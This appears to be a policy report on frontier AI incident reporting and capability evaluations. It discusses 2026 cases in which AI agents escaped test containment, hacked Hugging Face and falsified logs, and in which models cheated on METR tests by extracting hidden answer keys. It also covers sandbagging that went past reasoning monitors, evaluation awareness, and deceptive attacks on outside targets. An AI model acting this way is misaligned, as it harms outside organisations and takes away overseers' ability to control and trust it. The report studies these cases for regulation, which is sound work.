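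Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can check how officials would have applied the bill because Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which SB 53 requires. New York's shorter deadline would not by itself have changed the result, because it applies only to incidents that qualify for reporting.

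### The same attack under EU law

The AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49) by its results. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

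With no fifty-person or billion-dollar minimum, a much smaller event can qualify. The clause on fundamental rights is most likely to apply. If the five datasets held personal information about people in the EU, the attack may have involved a breach of data-protection law. A regulator would still have to establish whose duty was breached, since Hugging Face was the victim. The attack might also qualify as property damage, depending on what it cost Hugging Face to investigate and repair its systems.

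The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better. Its five-day reporting deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and its drafters gave cyberattacks and the copying of model weights as examples. An intrusion by OpenAI's own agents that lasted more than two days seems close to what the drafters had in mind.

The AI Act may not have covered this model at all, because it regulates providers that place models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had kept to itself. Under a recital to the Act, which guides interpretation without creating duties, a model that a company uses purely for internal purposes need not count as being on the market, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a research test meets those conditions. A regulator could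 reply that the test affected the rights of the people whose data the agents reached. An EU regulator therefore had a stronger claim to a report than California did, but that claim was far from certain.

### What the 2026 incidents prove

The July attack is strong evidence for some of the claims behind a rule on loss of control. The agents were able to find and exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, they acted without being asked, and their containment failed in a real company. Earlier evidence of this kind came largely from simulations. The attack is much weaker evidence of how released models behave, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

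The 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, so each one's decision could influence the next. Statistically, this is closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of separate agents, so the 700 attackers don't show that an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack.

Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta has also disclosed incidents. These cases make it less likely that the July attack came from a mistake specific to OpenAI.

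The largest count of incidents so far came from an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not from SB 53. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If those figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents.

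No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

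To turn the count of 80 into a rate, an analyst would also need to know how many test runs OpenAI had carried out, how long they lasted and how closely anyone was watching. Eighty failures in 10,000 runs would be alarming, but 80 in 100 million would suggest that failures were rare or that monitoring missed most of them. A company that monitors more closely will also find more failures, so the developer with the highest count may just have the best monitoring.

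Bonta based the lawsuit on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Under those laws, he can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices without having to show that it failed to report an incident under SB 53. He requests penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, well below the maximum in SB 53, although he also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

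### Late notice

Some incidents became public months after they happened. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but this was not publicly known until Reuters reported it in September. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which it announced on July 21. If an outside body had known about the May activity, it might have asked whether the tests should continue.

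The complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. When a foreign government's systems are the target, delay mainly harms people outside California, who need to know which records the models reached and whether those systems are still exposed. SB 53 requires a developer to report a qualifying incident to Cal OES, but not to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. That organisation would have to rely on data-breach laws, contracts or the developer's goodwill. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organisations.

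A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Under California's 15-day rule, a developer that finds an intrusion three months late still has 15 days to report it. A shorter deadline would speed up reporting after discovery, but it wouldn't help developers discover intrusions sooner. Earlier discovery requires better monitoring, which OpenAI itself has since asked California to require for models in training or under evaluation.

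### Redactions and confidential filings

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable because a full description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a detailed account of its testing methods could give competitors expensive research.

The company decides what to remove, and no official has to approve it. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. It must keep the complete text for five years, but the act sets no date on which a redaction must end. If a detail was dangerous in 2026 because a flaw had not been fixed, the company does not have to restore it even if it is harmless by 2028.

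Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Legislators wrote in the act that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Engineers may also write more frankly about a near-disaster if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read the report. Cal OES and the attorney general can pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks of doing so.

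Confidentiality makes the evidence on catastrophic risk much harder to check. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a division of labour in which companies disclose the evidence behind their practices and government bodies verify it. Independent researchers can't repeat an analysis they have never seen, so everyone depends on how well a small number of officials check the confidential evidence.

NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, in which pilots and controllers describe their mistakes, and it publishes many of the accounts with identifying details removed. These accounts can stay fairly detailed because the reports come from thousands of flights. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers, so even a short account of an unusual incident may identify the company. Officials who promise anonymity will therefore have to remove more of what makes the account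 useful.

### Findings that could help an attacker

Some evidence is dangerous to publish, no matter who holds it. Suppose evaluators discover that phrasing a request a certain way reliably gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen. The full result would be strong evidence for a rule because it would show exactly how the safeguards fail, but it would also show readers how to get the instructions. The same was true of the vulnerability used against Hugging Face until engineers repaired it, and it is true of the questions in the classified federal benchmark.

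Published studies will tend to show milder risks than officials and companies know about, because the more serious a finding is, the stronger the case for withholding it. A commenter may therefore be right that the public evidence for a rule is weak and still underestimate the risk. But a regulator can abuse the same reasoning to defend any weak case by claiming that the best evidence for it is secret.

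Partial disclosure can reduce the problem. An evaluator could publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the skill of the testers while leaving out the prompts. For a software flaw, the evaluator could publish the details once a fix is available. Outsiders could not repeat the test under either approach, but they could judge whether a claim rests on a few attempts or thousands.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

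Outside evaluators could in principle use information the public can't see to report whether a company's account is true, but most need the company's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research material covering the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Both groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

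Their report is still some of the best evidence available, and it is critical of OpenAI. It describes the falsified logs and warns that future models could outsmart their developers. But it covers what the agents did and leaves open what OpenAI's managers knew and when. What the managers knew matters more for deciding whether companies can be left to police themselves.

Auditors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Even an evaluator that takes no fee loses its work if a company stops giving it access. Saurous's remark is more credible because it describes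 a weakness in his own organisation's position.

Letting companies choose their evaluators has advantages. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and a company will show more to a group it trusts. An outsider with a legal right of access might get only the minimum the law requires. The shortage of experts also makes it harder to separate the people who write the rules from those who check compliance and those who must comply. Three people who worked on the report by Ziosi and her co-authors have since moved, one each to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they make it hard to find an expert with no connection to the industry.

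California has started to regulate AI auditors' conflicts of interest. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. These rules address the clearest conflicts, but they don't remove the pressure Saurous described, because the developer still decides whether to commission an audit. A panel advising Newsom has proposed that state officials assign the evaluators instead.

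Registration under AB 1405 becomes compulsory in 2029, although the governor has ordered agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Until registration is compulsory, a developer that wants an audit can still largely choose its auditor.

### What the state offices have published

Very little of this material had reached the public by December 2026. The web page for the state's reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has instructions for developers and members of the public on how to file a confidential report. It doesn't list how many reports have been received, and no count appears to be public elsewhere. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had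 met the act's incident-reporting thresholds when the legislature passed it. A lack of reports could therefore mean that companies are ignoring the law, or that no incident has qualified.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These summaries will contain only anonymised totals and will leave out anything that could expose trade secrets or endanger security. SB 53 requires little detail even in the underlying incident reports, which must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Companies don't have to report how many times they had run the same test safely, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often models fail. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework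 is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals to expand incident reporting, but those would need new legislation.

New York's reports will go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to report incidents until January, so DIGIT has no incident reports to publish yet. Being part of a financial regulator may help the office, since bank supervisors routinely handle confidential records from the companies they oversee. Narayan suggests that states could share frontier AI reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. An official in one state could then notice that two companies had reported the same kind of failure to different offices.

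Sharing would not help with models that no developer reports on. In response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. SB 53 encourages reports about models below the frontier but does not require them. If someone released such a worm, its victims might be the first to know. They can send a report to Cal OES, which may review it but is not required to.

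## Tests of what models can do

Capability evaluations can warn officials earlier than incident reports, which come only after something has gone wrong. Testers check whether a model can do things that would help an attacker or let it escape control, often before the public can use it. How they produce a test score heavily affects what a regulator can infer from it.

### From a threat to a score

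A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail on one set of biology questions to follow an evaluation from beginning to end:

1. The testers choose a threat. OpenAI chose a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and it expects such a person to struggle most with hands-on laboratory skills.
2. They turn the threat into tasks. OpenAI used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.
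3. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They may vary the prompts, supply tools, allow more time, or use a version of the model trained not to refuse.
4. They score the answers. Astra got 55.78%. It also refused some questions, and by counting those as correct OpenAI reached an upper estimate of 63.11%.
5. They compare the score with a threshold. SecureBio had given the questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

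Astra therefore scored more than twice the expert average. A novice with access to it would get better answers to this kind of written problem than most virologists could give. Researchers use separate human trials to study whether such access helps novices get further in a laboratory.

There is no basis in virology for treating the 80th percentile as the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and the way refusals are scored can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI ran three other tests for the same threat. On one, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the threshold of 80%. With refusals and partial answers counted as correct, it scored 90%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, though the raw scores would have put it above on only two. As a precaution, OpenAI treated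 Astra as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help with known threats.

OpenAI has less to compare Astra with when it tests for the next level, "Critical", which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests of biological prediction. But OpenAI wrote that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

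### Simulated attacks and tests of conduct

Question sets are easy to repeat, but a model that can answer questions about breaking into a network may still fail partway through doing it. To test long operations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

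AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

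| Model | "The Last Ones", full attacks | "Cooling Tower", full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the models with confidence. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and a result of 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, so a single extra success raised the published figure by ten percentage points. One clean success is still enough to show a regulator that a model can do this at all. An attacker could also keep trying, although in a real network the first failed attempt might alert the victim.

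AISI's ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders, the model starts with network access, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

Testers also check whether a model stays within its instructions, which measures its propensities as well as its abilities. To test Astra, AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that in 60 of 499 runs Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote harmful code as a contribution to an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI ruled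 out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

Changing the wording cut the rate by a factor of about 30. A regulator can't treat either figure as Astra's rate of misbehavior, because the rate depends on how carefully people write its instructions. The rate of 2 in 500 still matters, since a company might run a model millions of times.

Testers sometimes learn by accident how models behave. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope during a routine range test begun in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused two of them, and models from another laboratory caused the rest.

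### What a pass and a failure are worth

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability under the test's conditions, but a failure may reflect only weak testing, as Bengio and colleagues warned. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range after getting stuck in its ordinary office-computer sections. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. About a month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range. A regulator who had concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks, with no new product launch to prompt a retest. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends that evaluators test systems throughout their lifecycle, and this case is a good argument for doing so.

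Test results also depend on the budget for each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per range attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Even if a model failed ten out of ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI accordingly describes its own results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

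A high test score can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI thought such recall might have inflated the score, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Regulators should rely on the second version, on which Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

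One biology test, which OpenAI has now retired, could understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI showed the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but did not tell it how many would. Astra scored 0.0%. Anyone who knew there was one right answer could have got 20% by guessing, so the zero may reflect the test's format more than the model's knowledge of biology. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was one right answer from a variable in the test software with "single_true" in its name.

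### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Because test failures are ambiguous, a developer may have to act before it knows what its model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

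OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and arranged for government bodies and outside groups to test it.

After the earlier uncertainty, the system card of September 3 reported that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's experts had asked the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had the model attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also used a previously unknown flaw to gain higher privileges on the operating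 system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, since the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. But the definition of Critical depends on the words "many" and "hardened", and outsiders can't judge how well the evidence fits it because OpenAI withheld the names of the products it tested. Withholding them is reasonable while people may still be using unpatched versions.

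"Cannot rule out" also gives no probability. A company could honestly write it whether it thought the chance of Critical capability was 5% or 95%. A regulator can still use the phrase as a trigger for strict measures. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed something similar for higher-risk models. Until tests improve, developers would leave a wider safety margin and apply strict measures at lower levels of estimated risk. This will delay some harmless models. The delay for Astra was short. OpenAI decided that its new safeguards were sufficient and began releasing the model on the day it published the system card, so "Critical" does not necessarily mean that the company will withhold a model.

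### Threats to validity

Kasirzadeh borrows two standards from social science. A test is valid if it measures what the testers want to measure, and reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. Frontier evaluations have problems with both, and the two problems affect a regulator's conclusions differently.

Some tests have become too easy. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Only six tasks in the test suite for these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and that GPT-5.5 completed five every time and could always solve the sixth when given more tokens. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

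Once a test is saturated in this way, it gives a regulator only a lower bound on a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that early comparisons obscured a large gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview at developing exploits, because scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum. Harder tests would help, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, but scores from the old and new versions of a test don't form a single trend. Old results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year.

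Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI simulated the deployment of Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning it allowed the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

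OpenAI tried to correct for this. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion. That is mildly reassuring, but the correction covers only suspicion that a model writes down. The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the 60 bad runs are weaker evidence of danger than they appear.

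A model that recognises it is being tested could also underperform on purpose in tests of ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI has not shown that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it said that if the model tried, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A regulator should therefore give low scores from the newest models less weight than low scores from older ones.

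Testers also switch safeguards off. OpenAI tested for Critical biological capability with a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and SecureBio ran its capability tests without the filters that protect the public product. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, and it approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it overstates what an ordinary user could obtain. A regulator needs separate results with the safeguards on to assess ordinary use, and it would be a mistake to use either set of results in place of the other.

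Results from tests with safeguards off may also show early what open-weight models will do once users have them. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this smaller gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

### Three time horizons for one model

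METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a scoring rule can move a result. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimated the length of task it would complete half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the secret tests that METR would use for grading. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the result in three ways:

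| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

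METR considered none of the three figures robust, and they measure somewhat different things. The lowest is the best starting point for a regulator interested in how much work the model will do as instructed. The cheating also matters to a regulator worried about a model that evades controls, because finding a hidden answer key is itself a relevant skill. But the highest figure overstates the model's programming ability, since stealing the answer to a day-long problem may take much less skill than solving it. Had METR published only its usual figure, a time horizon of 11 hours, readers would not have learned about the cheating, which was the most important finding.

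METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside evaluator's judgement depended partly on the company's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

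METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. It added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra came out just over two months later. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems alongside a tempting target they were forbidden to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra was also far better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. OpenAI's training may have worked, as several of its tests suggest, but the tests alone can't rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't settle the question if they see only the finished model, so it proposes giving them deeper access to companies' internal systems.

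### Comparing results across companies

Thresholds also differ from company to company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of three leading developers. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped cyber from its policy's thresholds in February 2026, although it still runs tests. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, so a regulator would learn little from seeing that one company had declared a dangerous capability and another had not.

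Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold with a shared measurement procedure that outsiders could audit. Companies could still adopt stricter limits. For cyber risk, they would express the minimum as expected harm. They treat performance on AISI's 32-step range as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out long attacks, but stress that it does not directly measure how often real criminals would succeed. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a capability score is only an input to an estimate of risk.

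A shared procedure would make companies' results easier to compare, but it would not make a poor test valid, and a single official test might saturate or leak into training data like any other. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative. They could not propose a threshold for biological weapons because they found the public evidence too limited to support a number.

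## Trials that measure how much AI helps an attacker

A model can outscore virologists on written questions and still add little to what an attacker could do. The attacker might have found the same answers online, or might fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help. To measure how much a model helps, researchers run trials in which some participants get the model and others get only existing tools. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between their results is the model's uplift.

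### How the comparison group changes the answer

Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a new model. How much the model helps depends on what the other group has, as these invented figures show:

| Comparison group | Success rate | Success with the new model is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 10 |
| Web search | 5% | 2 |
| Last year's model | 9% | 1.1 |

A developer could truthfully tell officials that its model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed, or that it hardly changes anything.

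Some early evidence had no comparison group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots took less than an hour to identify candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to get them. The result was alarming, but the exercise could not show how far the students would have got with only a search engine.

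Most later trials compare a model with web search. This comparison fits the California and New York statutes, which exclude information that people can find elsewhere in similar form. But web search without AI is becoming an artificial baseline, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers have to block these summaries to keep AI out of the web-search group.

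Comparing a new model with an older one shows what a single release adds, but it can hide a trend. If each of ten successive models raises the success rate by 10% over the previous one, no release looks alarming, yet together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. A regulator has to keep one baseline fixed to see the total increase. Developers' policies often don't name a baseline. Anterola and colleagues found that, of the cyber thresholds at three leading companies, only Google DeepMind's specifies one, "without generative AI".

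Marginal risk, the danger a model adds, can differ greatly from uplift because it also depends on how many people try to cause harm and on what else stops them. A large uplift on a step that was never the obstacle adds almost no risk. A model could also add risk by persuading more people to try, even if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

### The two studies of January 2024

The first well-known trials appeared within days of each other. In one, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

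Eight specialists scored each written plan from 1 to 9 on its biology and on its practicality. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan scoring 9 on one and 1 on the other got 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. They found no statistically significant difference between the scores of plans made with and without a model, and concluded that these models could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack.

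Twelve teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. A simple comparison of four teams with eight would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were nearly two standard deviations, so the average assisted plan would have to beat about 97% of unassisted ones. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the people in each team probably mattered much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated a result that concerned only planning when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

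OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public one. The biologists' larger gain may therefore come partly from the missing safeguards.

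OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by luck, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. Five measures, five tasks and two groups give 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each result needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

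Dropping the correction after seeing the data would have been bad practice, but the researchers could have reported the same numbers as a significant uplift if they had named total accuracy, an obvious choice, as the main measure in advance. OpenAI warned that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while in a test for dangerous capabilities a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

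### The laboratory trial of 2025

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether people could do the laboratory work, which neither of the previous studies had tested. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

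Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They had no protocol, so they had to work out a method and pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

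Results on the individual tasks gave stronger signs that the models helped. In the assisted group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The assisted group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got past 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the assisted group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, and this difference was significant. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment and because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

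Assembling DNA went worse. People who had the models asked for materials sooner but got the right ones no more often, because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching, such as judging whether cells look healthy. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image to a model.

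Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence, the pooled estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher because it also uses data from tasks where the assisted group did better. Pooling is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but participants' conversations with the models suggest that AI gave good help with growing cells and bad help with assembling DNA.

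### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. In a small trial, or one where nearly everyone fails, the data will rarely be surprising even if the model helps a lot. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect a trial's power.

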